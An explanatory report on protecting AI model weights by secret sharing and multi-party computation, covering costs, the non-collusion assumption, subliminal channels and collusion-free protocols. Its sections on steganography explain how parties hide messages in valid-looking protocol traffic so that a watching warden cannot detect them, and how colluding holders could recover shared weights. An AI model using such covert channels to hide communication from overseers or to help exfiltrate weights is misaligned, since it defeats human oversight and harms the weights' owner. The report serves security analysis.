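# Collusion-free and collusion-preserving protocols, and the limits set by out-of-band channels

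## Secret-shared model weights and the assumption that holders do not collude

Secret sharing splits a secret into several pieces, called shares, so that one share alone reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone who combines enough shares can recover it. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the output. A group of organisations can use the two together to compute on data that none of them can read.

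The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them from a company's server has the model. The company can make this theft harder by splitting every weight into shares and storing the shares on servers run by different organisations. Each organisation, called a holder, runs one server and stores one share of each weight. An authorised set is any group of holders whose shares together determine the weights.

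The protection depends on the non-collusion assumption that no authorised set of holders pools its shares or misuses them jointly. Many MPC papers give this assumption only a sentence, but a smaller body of work studies whether protocol design can do anything about collusion. A collusion-free protocol lets the parties communicate no more than they could through an ideal trusted party, provided they have no other channel. A collusion-preserving protocol adds no communication of its own, whatever outside channels the parties already have. To judge what either could do for shared weights, we first need to know what secret sharing and ordinary MPC do and do not guarantee.

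### Splitting one weight

Protocols of this kind compute with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 100, 60 + 55 makes 15. If everyone agrees to read the last two digits as decimals, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 37. The upper half of the range can represent negative numbers, so that 75 means −0.25. Real systems use binary and a far larger limit, such as 2^64.

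In additive secret sharing, the owner splits 37 between two servers by drawing a number uniformly at random from 0 to 99, say 82, and sending it to server A. Server B receives 37 − 82 = −45, which wraps to 55. Adding the two shares gives 137, which wraps to 37.

Server A's share reveals nothing about the weight, because the owner drew it without using the weight. Server B's share depends on the weight but also reveals nothing about it. Whether the weight is 37, 12 or any other value, each of the hundred possible draws gives B a different number, so B receives every value from 0 to 99 with probability 1/100. If B receives 55, the weight is 37 if A holds 82, and 12 if A holds 57. B therefore cannot rule out any weight, even with more computing power.

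Additive sharing needs every share to recover a weight, so losing one share destroys it. In Adi Shamir's 1979 threshold scheme, any k of the n shares recover the secret, while k − 1 of them reveal nothing. The owner picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each holder its value at a different nonzero point. With k = 2 the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the owner works modulo 101, a prime, because the scheme needs division, and draws the slope 45. The shares of the weight 37 are then the values of 37 + 45x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 82, 26 and 71. Holders 1 and 2 can together compute the slope as 26 − 82 = −56, which is 45 modulo 101, and subtract it from holder 1's share to get 82 − 45 = 37. Holder 1 alone has a single point, and one line passes through it for each of the 101 possible weights.

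A low k keeps the service running when a server fails, but it also lets a smaller group of colluding holders reconstruct the weights.

### Running a model on shares

The servers still have to answer queries without reconstructing the weights. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. The user can split a prompt into shares, just as the owner splits the weights. The servers can then add two secret-shared numbers without communicating, because each server adds its own shares of the two numbers and the results are shares of the sum.

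To multiply two shared numbers, the servers must exchange messages, because the product contains cross terms that mix A's shares with B's. A standard solution, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes, is the Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Somebody prepares the triple and shares it out in advance. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal to each other the differences ε = x − a and δ = y − b, which look random to both because neither server knows a or b. The product is xy = c + εb + δa + εδ, and each server can compute its own share of the right-hand side. For example, if the weight is x = 37 and the input is y = 2, with a = 60, b = 9 and c = 40 (540, wrapped), the differences wrap to 77 and 93. The formula gives 40 + 693 + 5,580 + 7,161 = 13,474, which wraps to 74, the product of 37 and 2.

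Each mask of this kind is safe to use only once. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS* that if two values had the same mask, subtracting one masked value from the other would expose the difference between the secrets. The servers therefore use up fresh random material with every query. In many designs a separate party, the dealer, produces this material. The non-collusion assumption also covers the dealer, because a dealer who knows a and learns ε from one server can compute x.

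*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is a complete system of this kind for language models. The model owner splits each weight into three random numbers that add up to it, and each of three servers stores two of them, so any two servers together hold all three. At each layer, the servers use their shares of the weights and of the previous layer's output to compute shares of the new output. The hard parts are the non-linear functions between the matrix multiplications, which need comparisons and exponentials. PUMA approximates one of these functions, GeLU, as zero for inputs below −4, as the input itself above 3, and with low-degree polynomials in between.

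### What it costs for language models

Dong and colleagues needed about five minutes to generate one token (a word or part of one) with the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B, and believed that nobody had run a model that large under MPC before. The maximum size has grown little since then. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems that run Transformers, the architecture of current language models, under cryptographic protection. The largest model in these systems went from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024 and has stayed there, while public models have passed a trillion. The audit also lists a 70-billion-parameter result but excludes it from the count because the encryption was only partial.

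The table gives the reported figures for generating one token on three systems. SIGMA uses a dealer and two servers with GPUs, PUMA uses three servers, and BumbleBee runs between two parties on ordinary processors.

| System | Measured, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB (plus 255–419 GB of keys) | 115 s, 58 GB (plus 1.4 TB) | 384 s, 188 GB (plus 4.9 TB) |
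| PUMA | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |

These rows can't be read as a ranking, because SIGMA's times leave out key preparation and PUMA's 164 seconds is the extra time for a second token, without the initial processing of the prompt. Das and colleagues found only one pair of systems, out of 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems, whose published results allow a direct comparison. The projections extend curves from much smaller models, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so the protected versions are roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

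Sending the projected 18 to 58 GB of traffic per token for a 70-billion-parameter model over a 100-megabit-per-second link would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the servers were. Holders could shorten this by putting their machines in one building with a fast local network, but they would lose some of the separation that was the reason for having several holders.

Recent engineering gains are small compared with this gap. Ma and colleagues run BERT- and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than SIGMA. *MPCache* (2025), which prunes the stored context that makes attention demanding to compute, cuts the time per token by up to 2.01 times and the communication by up to 8.37 times. Some of the published speed also comes from protecting less. By default, Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public and hide only the user's input. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction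 Prediction* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a small drug-screening model. Each server would send 41.5 MB per sample if the drug, the protein and the weights were all secret, but 0.505 MB if only the drug were secret and the model were redesigned to take advantage of that.

### What a security proof covers

*On the Composition of Secure Multi-Party Protocols* (Lindell, 2002) sets out the usual definition of security for MPC, which compares two worlds. In the ideal world, the parties hand their inputs to an incorruptible outsider, called the ideal functionality, which computes the function and returns to each party its prescribed output. In the real world, the parties run the protocol among themselves without this outsider. The protocol is secure if, for every real-world attacker, there is an ideal-world attacker, called the simulator, that produces essentially the same distribution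 of inputs and outputs. Since the simulator has only what the ideal functionality gives to corrupted parties, the real-world attacker can have gained nothing more.

The simulator can easily reproduce what one server receives in the two-server scheme. The server's share of each weight is a uniformly random number, and so are the masked differences it receives during a multiplication. The simulator draws its own random numbers, and nobody can tell them from the real ones.

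Every such theorem has a corruption threshold, the largest number t of the n parties that the attacker may control. Lindell summarises the classic results of the 1980s. If t is below n/3, the parties can compute any function securely, and every honest party is guaranteed to receive its output. The same holds for t below n/2 if the parties have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that all recipients get the same message from a sender. If t is n/2 or more, privacy is still possible, but corrupted parties may get their output while preventing honest parties from getting theirs.

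A theorem also depends on an assumption about how corrupted parties behave. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive, while malicious parties may send anything. Protocols against malicious parties typically add commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment fixes a value that others cannot yet read and the sender cannot later change. With a zero-knowledge proof, a party can convince others that a statement is true, such as that a message follows from the committed values by the rules of the protocol, without revealing anything else. Of the 62 systems for language models that Das and colleagues counted, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four allow malicious ones.

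All these definitions assume a monolithic adversary, a single attacker who sees everything the corrupted parties see and chooses everything they do. This assumption is cautious, because a protocol that withstands perfectly coordinated parties also withstands poorly coordinated ones. But parties controlled by one attacker have no need to communicate, so the definitions do not distinguish protocols whose messages could carry hidden information between corrupted parties from those whose messages could not.

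Researchers prove security against an attacker who controls up to a threshold number of holders, and they assume that no more than that number will collude. Dong and colleagues guarantee PUMA's security against a semi-honest attacker who controls at most one of the three servers, since any two servers form an authorised set. In the two-server example, an attacker who controls both servers sees 82 and 55 and adds them to recover the weight. A simulator that knows only the output of the computation could not produce two shares that add up to the right weight, so this kind of proof cannot cover an attacker who controls both servers.

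The theorem does not depend on how a coalition forms. Two holders may agree to pool their shares, or one intruder may break into both without their knowledge. An authorised set of holders can also run the protocol exactly as written, without pooling their shares, on prompts the owner never approved.

### What the assumption rests on in deployed systems

The best-documented deployments of split trust collect statistics about software users. In the Prio protocol, an application splits each measurement into two shares and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up its shares, and the two sums combine to give the total for all users. Barnes, Cook and colleagues, who are drafting a standard for such protocols, state in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026) that no server sees an individual measurement as long as at least one server follows the protocol honestly.

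The rest depends on who runs the servers. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) reports that for Firefox, Mozilla ran one server and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), which runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, ran the other. For statistics on COVID-19 exposure notifications, ISRG shared the task with the US National Institutes of Health. ISRG's *Introducing Prio Services* describes the recipients as "processors that do not share data with each other". This is a promise about conduct, backed by the two organisations' separate management, any contracts they have signed, and the reputation each would lose by breaking it.

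ISRG now offers the second server as a service called Divvi Up. In *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, Geoghegan and Jones (2026) report more than three years of continuous operation, 4.5 billion processed measurements, and an estimated cloud bill of about $2,000 a month for a server that handles 100 million measurements a week. Computation on shares can be cheap when the computation is a sum. Finding a partner is harder. Geoghegan and Jones write that earlier systems had trouble finding independent operators, a problem their hosted service is meant to remove, and Dauterman and colleagues report that Meta at first needed months to bring one new advertiser into a joint computation.

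Storing the shares on machines rented from several cloud companies does not make the holders independent. Dauterman and colleagues explain that the developer who rents the machines still administers all of them, so a thief with the developer's credentials gets every share. They found a similar weakness in firms that keep cryptocurrency for clients. Such firms split a signing key across several hardware modules, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls the most widely deployed use of MPC in blockchains. But in the firms they surveyed, one company sets up and maintains all the modules, and its clients cannot check that it did so honestly. Dauterman and colleagues think a good approximation to independence is to use different organisations with their own administrators, on different clouds and different hardware, possibly in different countries.

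Research prototypes do not test the assumption that holders do not collude, and they can measure speed without doing so. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports inference among up to 63 parties, on eleven servers rented from Alibaba Cloud. Adding parties raises the number of people who must collude only if different people control the parties.

The assumption that holders do not collude would be harder to justify for model weights than for telemetry. Each of the millions of measurements that users send is worth little to a server operator and goes out of date. A leading model's weights are a single, very valuable asset, and the same few holders keep the shares for as long as the model is in service. Divvi Up's good record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two operators who secretly compared their shares would leave no trace in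 the protocol, and outsiders could not know how often this had happened.

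## Hidden messages inside protocol traffic

Two holders who want to compare their shares can telephone each other. A telephone call is an out-of-band channel, which is any way for the parties to communicate outside the protocol. The protocol itself may also let them communicate, because the servers send each other large amounts of random-looking data, and a server can hide a message in that data by choosing its random numbers deliberately. Cryptographers call hidden communication inside valid-looking protocol messages a subliminal channel. A protocol designer cannot prevent telephone calls but does decide what the protocol's messages look like.

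### The prisoners and the warden

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. Ordinary encryption would hide the plan but show the warden that they have something to hide, so they need steganography, which hides the existence of the secret message. The honest parties in a multi-party protocol are in the warden's position, since they see the traffic and can stop if something looks wrong.

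*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem of hidden messages to schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which encrypted reports would pass through a host. The receiver had to know that the reports were genuine, and the host had to know that they contained only the agreed data, so the host got a key that decrypted every report. Simmons noticed that this check fails if two different encrypted texts decrypt to the same report, because the sender can transmit one to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host sees the report it expected in either case and lets it through.

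Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, can hide much more than one bit. In the ElGamal scheme, a prime p and a base w are public, and the signer has a secret key u. To sign a message m, the signer draws a random number r, computes x = w^r modulo p, and solves m = ux + ry modulo p − 1 for y. The signature is the pair (x, y). Simmons uses the hidden message as r. With p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, a signer who wants to hide a 3 in the signature on the message 19 computes x = 5^3 = 125, which is 10 modulo 23. Then y is 5, because 7·10 + 3·5 = 85, which is 19 modulo 22. An accomplice who knows u computes 19 − 70 = −51, which is 15 modulo 22, and divides by y = 5 to get 3. Everyone else sees a valid signature. The hidden message can be as long as the visible one, but the accomplice needs the secret key and could use it to forge the signer's signature.

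### Redrawing until the message fits

In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn analysed rejection sampling, a method that works for almost any kind of random message and doesn't give away a signing key. The two parties agree in advance on a secret key, which selects a function that turns any message into a few bits. Nobody without the key can tell these bits from random ones. The sender generates valid messages with fresh randomness until the function turns one into the bits they want to transmit, then sends that message. The receiver applies the same function to recover the bits.

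Suppose a server has to send a random number from 0 to 99 and uses it to pass on the bits 10. It draws 82, for which the function gives 01, then 14, which gives 11, and then 67, which gives 10, so it sends 67. An honest server could just as well have sent 67, so no check on the validity of single messages will catch this. Even a zero-knowledge proof that the message follows the protocol would succeed, because the message does follow it.

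Hopper and colleagues hid one bit in each message. A sender who wants a message to carry k hidden bits succeeds with probability 1/2^k per draw, and needs about 2^k draws on average. At 8 bits per message, that is 256 draws, so sending a 128-bit encryption key takes 16 messages and about 4,096 draws in total, which is very little work for a computer. At 32 bits per message, the key would need only four messages, but each would take over four billion draws. A sender with plenty of messages to send has no reason to hide that many bits in each.

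Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, proved that a sender who can only sample messages, without using knowledge of how they are made, cannot do much better than rejection sampling. For a highly secure and reliable channel, hiding k bits in a message takes at least about 2^k/(2e) draws, or 47 for 8 bits. Parties to a cryptographic protocol usually do know how their messages are made. If the protocol tells a server to send a uniformly random 64-bit number, the server can send 64 bits of encrypted text instead, using only one draw, because good encryption also looks uniformly random. Where a message doesn't allow this substitution, rejection sampling can still hide a few bits in it.

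### How much randomness the sender needs

The method fails if the sender has too few messages to choose from. Suppose an honest party would send one message 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. For a quarter of all keys, only the rare message stands for the bit the sender wants, so the sender always sends it. Across all keys, the rare message is sent about 30% of the time, and a warden who keeps a tally will notice.

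The relevant measure is min-entropy, which is h bits when the most likely message has probability 1/2^h. A message that the protocol fixes completely has zero bits, and a uniformly random 64-bit number has 64. Hopper and colleagues require more than one bit, so that every possible message has a probability below one half. If a sender's messages have too little min-entropy, the sender can treat several in a row as one.

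In their definition of security, the warden may collect as many ordinary messages as he likes and even choose the hidden text. He then receives either messages that carry the text or ordinary ones, and has to tell which. The method is secure if no efficient warden does noticeably better than guessing.

Dedić and colleagues report that the original proof for the method was flawed, and they supply a new analysis. If the sender hides k bits in each of n messages, and each message has h bits of min-entropy, the warden's advantage over guessing is about n² · 2^(2k−h). For the 128-bit key in 16 messages, k is 8 and the advantage is about 2^(24−h), which is one in a trillion when h is 64 and one in 256 when h is 32. If the two parties also keep a synchronised count of the messages, the advantage stays negligible whatever the min-entropy, but each message fails to decode with probability of about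 2^(k−h).

All these results assume that the sender can draw as many independent messages as needed from the same starting point. Hopper and colleagues warn that a person writing letters may not be able to do this. A computer can do it by rerunning the same protocol step with new random numbers.

### Why private protocols have room for hidden messages

Designers can't remove the randomness from a private protocol's messages without losing privacy. If a server's message depended only on its private input and public information, anyone who received it could compute the message each possible input would produce and see which one matched. For a yes-or-no input, this would mean computing two messages.

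Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, the paper that introduced the notion, saw this as the heart of the problem. The argument that follows from it has three premises:

1. A protocol that keeps its inputs private has to send messages that contain randomness.
2. If one-way functions exist, a sender can hide content in such messages so that no efficient observer can detect it.
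3. In the standard communication model, the parties choose their random numbers themselves while the protocol runs, and their messages reach the others unaltered.

Two corrupted parties can then communicate more than the ideal functionality would let them. Suppose one of them learns a random 128-bit key. In an ideal world where the two cannot talk, the other could only guess the key, with a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. In the real protocol, the other party knows the key after 16 messages. No pair of separate simulators could reproduce this, so the protocol is not collusion-free. Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, state the result for any protocol whose messages have any entropy, which seems to rule out collusion-freeness for every protocol with an interesting level of privacy.

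The condition that one-way functions exist offers little hope of avoiding these subliminal channels, because most of cryptography depends on it too. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nobody has proved that they exist. Hopper and colleagues showed that secure steganography is possible exactly when they do, and encryption with short keys, commitments and digital signatures also need them.

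The premise about the communication model is easier to challenge. Lepinski and colleagues accept that nobody can detect hidden content in random messages, but they argue that a protocol can prevent it, for instance by making all random choices before the parties have any secrets to pass on. They also prove that public broadcast alone is not enough for this. Another possibility is for a warden to alter the messages in transit. Hopper and colleagues show that hidden text can survive limited changes, such as those wartime censors made when they deleted harmless-looking sentences from letters, but a warden who may replace every message with a fresh one destroys the hidden text.

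Both remedies address only the content of messages. A party can also signal by sending a valid message slightly late or by quitting the protocol at an agreed point. Hopper and colleagues treat the time at which each bit is sent as part of the channel, whereas Lepinski and colleagues group timing with winks and coughs as physical signals that their protocol does not stop. A system built on Lepinski and colleagues' proof would have to control timing separately.

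### Why MPC theory left the channel open

In 1985, Claude Crépeau designed a poker protocol that limited what a coalition of cheating players could do, and asked whether a protocol could eliminate the coalition's power entirely. According to Lepinski and colleagues, nobody answered his question for twenty years.

Researchers using the standard definition of security had no reason to look for hidden messages, because the definition assumes a monolithic adversary that already coordinates the corrupted parties in the ideal world. The simulator reproduces any hidden messages along with the rest of the traffic, so they don't invalidate the proof. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, shelat and Visconti, points out that universal composability, a stronger definition for protocols that run alongside others, also assumes a monolithic adversary. A protocol can therefore be proven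 secure and still let its corrupted parties send each other keys.

Such a proof is enough when the aim is to protect the honest parties' inputs, but not when the coordination is itself harmful. Two poker players who know each other's hands have an advantage over the rest of the table, even if they learn nothing about anyone else's cards.

### Bidders who signalled with the last three digits

Auctions have the same weakness, and there is evidence of how competitors use a small channel in them. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences to use radio frequencies, and it offered 1,479 of them in an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Bidding went in rounds and stayed open on every licence until nobody raised any bid. After each round, the FCC published all the bids with the bidders' names. Bids often ran into the millions but were in whole dollars, so a bidder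 could use the last three digits to give the number of a market at almost no cost.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reconstructs a contest between USWest and McLeod over Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's bid of $287,000 had stood since round 24. The last three digits of USWest's bid matched Rochester's market number. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to retake the lead in Waterloo. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod then gave up Rochester.

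Only six of the 153 bidders regularly signalled, either with such codes or with plain retaliatory bids, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. In two of the three frequency blocks, these six paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that they make no claim about anyone's intentions. They also found that prices were not appreciably lower in the markets where signalling occurred. They think this comparison understates the effect, because a threat can keep prices down in markets where nobody has to carry it out.

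The FCC and every rival could read these signals, so they were not subliminal. A collusion-free protocol would not have stopped them, because it limits the parties to what the ideal functionality allows, and an ideal auctioneer who announced every bid to the dollar would also have announced the codes. The auction rules had to change, and the FCC later made bidders choose from nine fixed increments, which left no digits free to carry a code.

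Cryptography could undo a remedy of this kind. Alwen, shelat and Visconti consider an auction in which a secure protocol replaces the auctioneer, so that bidders need not worry about FCC insiders leaking bids. The protocol's messages would contain randomness, so a bidder could hide a three-digit market number in two messages, with 8 bits in each, and this time neither the FCC nor the other bidders could read it.

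A hidden channel in protocol traffic adds little for bidders who are willing to break the law and telephone each other, but it adds a great deal when the parties have no other way to communicate. Alwen, Katz and colleagues describe such a case, in which a large system picks participants at random from a pool of people who have never met and cannot contact each other. These participants would start without a shared key, but *Public Key Steganography* gives protocols that let two parties agree on one through innocent-looking messages.

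## Collusion-free protocols: isolating the players and forcing their messages

A party that has only one acceptable message to send cannot hide anything in it. Lepinski and colleagues based their 2005 protocols on this fact. Private protocols still need randomness, so the players must fix their random numbers before they have any secrets to pass on. Dishonest players must also not know their accomplices' numbers. The protocols achieve this with sealed paper envelopes, and much of the later criticism concerns them.

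### What the definition allows

Lepinski and colleagues describe tasks as games. At each stage, one player acts, and then every player learns something about the state of play. In poker, the actions are bets, folds and exchanges of cards.

In the ideal version, a trusted party runs the game and each player sits in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. A player can send the trusted party an action or a signal to abort, and receives only their own information about the game. Two dishonest players can still communicate a little through the game, because one can learn something from the other's bet. The definition allows this but rules out any further communication during the game.

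In the real version, the players run the protocol and can communicate at any moment only through the channel it prescribes. Ordinary MPC proofs use one simulator for all the corrupted parties. Here, each dishonest player has a separate simulator, isolated from the others.

In a real run, all dishonest players see exactly the same broadcast messages. Isolated simulators can't generate identical messages, because the messages depend on information that only some of the simulators have. Each simulator therefore outputs its notes when the game ends, and an efficient function f reconciles them into one consistent record.

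Let C be the set of dishonest players. At least one player must be honest. For all real strategies A_c, one for each player c in C, there must be ideal strategies S_c, called simulators, such that, whatever the honest players do, some function f makes the real and ideal records indistinguishable to any efficient test. The real record is (view_C, state), where view_C is everything the dishonest players saw and state is the course of the game. The ideal record is (f(out_C), state), where out_C is the simulators' combined notes. Since f takes only those notes as input, dishonest players who pool everything they saw in the protocol learn no more about the honest players than they could have learnt by pooling their notes on an ideal game.

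The definition thus lets dishonest players plan their strategies together before the game and compare notes after it, both of which people outside cryptography would call collusion. Lepinski and colleagues argue that no protocol can prevent what happens outside it, and that players cannot stay in Faraday cages forever. In poker, comparing notes is mostly harmless because the hand is over, but it can do harm when a secret keeps its value after the run, as a share of a model's weights does.

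The 2005 definition allows the simulator for one dishonest player to depend on the strategies of all the others. Alwen, Katz and colleagues think such definitions do not properly capture collusion-freeness. In their own definition, each simulator depends only on the strategy of the player it replaces.

### Three cards and a broadcast channel

A small game called H shows why public messages alone are not enough. A trusted party deals player 1 three cards, each red or black with equal probability, and nobody else sees them. Player 1 publicly guesses the colour of card 1, then player 2 guesses card 2, and player 3 guesses card 3. The trusted party then announces who was right.

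Suppose players 1 and 2 are dishonest. A monolithic adversary who controls both sees the cards through player 1 and makes both players win every time. If the players are isolated, player 2 receives nothing from player 1 except the guess about card 1. If player 1 always wins, that guess is always the true colour of card 1, which is independent of card 2, so player 2 can win no more than half the time. Player 1 could instead announce the colour of card 2. Player 2 would then repeat it and always win, but player 1 would win only when the two cards matched. Whatever strategy they agree on in advance, they can both win the same game at most half the time.

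Now suppose they play H through a protocol that uses only broadcast. Before the game, the two players agree on all the random numbers that either of them will use. Each then runs a private copy of the monolithic adversary with those numbers and feeds it every broadcast message. The copies start in the same state and receive the same messages, so they compute the same messages for each player to send. Player 2's copy also contains player 1's secret keys, so player 2 can read the messages that reveal the cards to player 1. Both players therefore win every time, which separated players cannot do in the ideal game, so the protocol is not collusion-free.

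The two players need no hidden messages for this attack, because player 2 knows everything player 1 knows. A protocol that allowed only one message at each step would therefore not stop it. A collusion-free protocol has to give player 1 a secret that player 2 doesn't know, even if the two have planned everything together.

### Hiding a secret from an accomplice

The 2005 protocol has a setup phase, which ends before the game starts, and a playing phase. The setup phase has three steps:

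1. The players use an ordinary MPC protocol to generate secret keys and a supply of random numbers for each player. Each player holds only shares of these secrets, so nobody knows any of them yet. The players also publish commitments to them.
2. Each player seals their shares of the other players' secrets in envelopes, one for each recipient, and puts the envelopes on the table.
3. Once all the envelopes are on the table, the players open the ones addressed to them, combine the shares and check the results against the commitments.

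The honest players stop the protocol if they see anyone open an envelope early, because that player could copy its contents into an envelope for an accomplice.

In a simplified example, player 1's secret key is the sum of three numbers modulo 100, one from each player. Players 1 and 2 agreed beforehand to contribute 70 and 58. Player 3, who is honest, draws 31 at random and seals it in an envelope for player 1. Player 1 opens it and computes 70 + 58 + 31 = 159, so the key is 59. Player 2 knows that the first two numbers sum to 28 modulo 100 but doesn't know player 3's number, so to player 2 all hundred possible keys remain equally likely.

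This is why at least one participant must be honest. If player 3 were also dishonest, all three could agree on their numbers beforehand, and player 1 would have no secret from anyone. The protocol also relies on honest players to check the messages and stop the game if something is wrong. One honest player among a hundred is enough, but the protocol cannot guarantee that the game will finish, because any player can abort.

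The players can hide messages in the random traffic of the setup phase, but this doesn't help them. They have no cards yet, so they could have agreed on anything in those messages before the protocol began.

All messages in the playing phase are public. The players follow the general MPC protocol that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published in 1987, in which they broadcast encrypted messages and prove in zero knowledge that each one is correct. Senders in the original protocol have some freedom in choosing a message's randomness, but the collusion-free version requires them to use the numbers from the setup phase, so only one encrypted message is correct at each step.

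The proof that a message is correct could still carry hidden information, because ordinary zero-knowledge proofs are random too. Lepinski and colleagues therefore use unique zero-knowledge proofs, which they had introduced in *Fair-Zero Knowledge*. The prover has a public key and a secret key. If a statement has only one witness (the secret information that makes it true), exactly one proof of it will pass the verifier's check. The protocol uses these proofs only for statements with a single witness.

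Anyone who knows the prover's secret key can read the witness from these proofs. If player 2 knew player 1's key, every proof by player 1 could carry a message to player 2 without the honest players noticing. Generating the key together over a public channel wouldn't prevent this, because player 1 could tell player 2 the decryption key in advance. The envelopes solve the problem because only player 1 receives the honest player's contribution to the key.

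During the playing phase, the other players can't predict a player's message, but they can verify that it is the only one they should accept. This property is called verifiable determinism or forced action. Players can choose only their moves in the game.

Players could avoid this remaining complexity by committing to a complete strategy at the start and letting an MPC protocol play the game. Lepinski and colleagues dismiss this idea because writing down a complete strategy for poker would take more symbols than there are elementary particles in the universe.

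### Where the construction stops working

The 2005 paper proves one positive theorem and three negative ones. The positive theorem assumes that trapdoor permutations exist. These are functions that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can efficiently invert.

| Theorem | Kind of game | Channels | Collusion-free protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every finite game with public actions | Broadcast and envelopes | Exists |
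| 2 | Some finite games with public actions, such as H | Broadcast only | Impossible |
| 3 | Some games with public actions and no fixed end | Broadcast and envelopes | Impossible |
| 4 | Some finite games with private actions | Broadcast and envelopes | Impossible |

The game has to be finite because a player's moves can carry hidden information. Player 1 can then reveal only a fixed number of bits of the secret key through its moves, and the players can make the key long enough that those bits are useless to an accomplice.

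A game without a fixed end has no such limit. Suppose the players repeat H until player 1 decides to stop, and player 1's envelopes contained 1,000 bits in total. Players 1 and 2 have agreed on a random string of 1,000 bits. In each round, player 1 guesses red if the next bit from the envelopes matches the next bit of the string, and black if it doesn't. The guesses look random to player 3. After 1,000 rounds, player 2 knows what was in the envelopes and can compute everything that player 1 can, so both win every round from then on. The players can't fix this by exchanging new envelopes during the game, because player 1 could tell player 2 the colour of a card in one of them.

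A service that runs a model for years has no fixed end either. The attack also requires one party to make a choice that an accomplice can see, as player 1 does in H. A holder whose server only computes on its shares makes no such choice, but a holder that could choose prompts or decide which queries to answer might.

Private actions can make a collusion-free protocol impossible even in short games. In the version of poker that the positive theorem covers, everyone sees which of the five cards a player exchanges. If the other players are supposed to learn only how many cards were exchanged, no collusion-free protocol exists. The choice among the 32 possible sets of cards has to affect the protocol's messages, at least in encrypted form. A dishonest player can compute the message that each choice would produce and pick one that signals the bit they want to send to an accomplice. In the ideal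 game, only the trusted party sees the choice.

Lepinski and colleagues prove the theorem with a variant of H in which player 1 guesses privately and player 2 has a one-in-ten chance of learning the guess. If the players are isolated, player 2 can win at most 55% of the time. In any real protocol, dishonest players can either exceed this rate or learn something the ideal game would have hidden.

Designers can avoid this by changing the game. The trusted party privately gives the player a random code for each possible action, and the player publicly announces the code for the action they choose. The player can use the announcement to signal to some extent, but the game now has public actions, so the positive theorem applies.

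### Randomness from a ballot box

A ballot box shuffles identical envelopes so that nobody knows their order, and it can supply random numbers that no player has chosen. Lepinski and Micali (2005), in *The Security Power of the Ballot Box*, state that players with envelopes and a ballot box can securely compute any function, even if an adversary with unlimited computing power corrupts all but one of them. They also say that the protocol is always collusion-free, even if the players' actions are secret, but they leave the proof of their main theorem to a later version. The claim about secret actions is compatible with the impossibility result for private actions, because that result covers only broadcast and plain envelopes.

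*Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design*, by Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski, describes a collusion-free protocol. The players sit far apart around a large table, and everybody can see who holds which envelope. A player represents a bit with five sealed envelopes, which contain the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in that order for a 0, and 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 for a 1. The protocol splits each bit into several such sequences, one for each player, which combine to give the bit. If a player could choose the order of the five numbers, the 120 possible orders would let them send six hidden bits to an accomplice, so the ballot box has to choose the order.

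The same trick lets a player copy a sealed bit without revealing it. Suppose the bit is 1. The player publicly seals the numbers 1 to 5 in five new envelopes and has the ballot box shuffle them. The player then opens them privately, reads 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, and reseals them. To turn this into 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, the player tells everyone to lay out the second envelope, then the fourth, fifth, third and first. The others learn nothing from the instruction, because a player copying a 0 would give the same one after reading 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, which is just as likely.

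The player must then prove that the copy is correct. They pair each envelope of the copy with the matching envelope of the original, have the box shuffle the five pairs, and open all of them in public. Every pair must contain two equal numbers, and the shuffle hides which position each pair came from. This test uses up both sequences, so in practice the player makes three copies at once and keeps two. The instruction is random, but the player cannot choose it, because any other instruction would produce a copy that fails the test.

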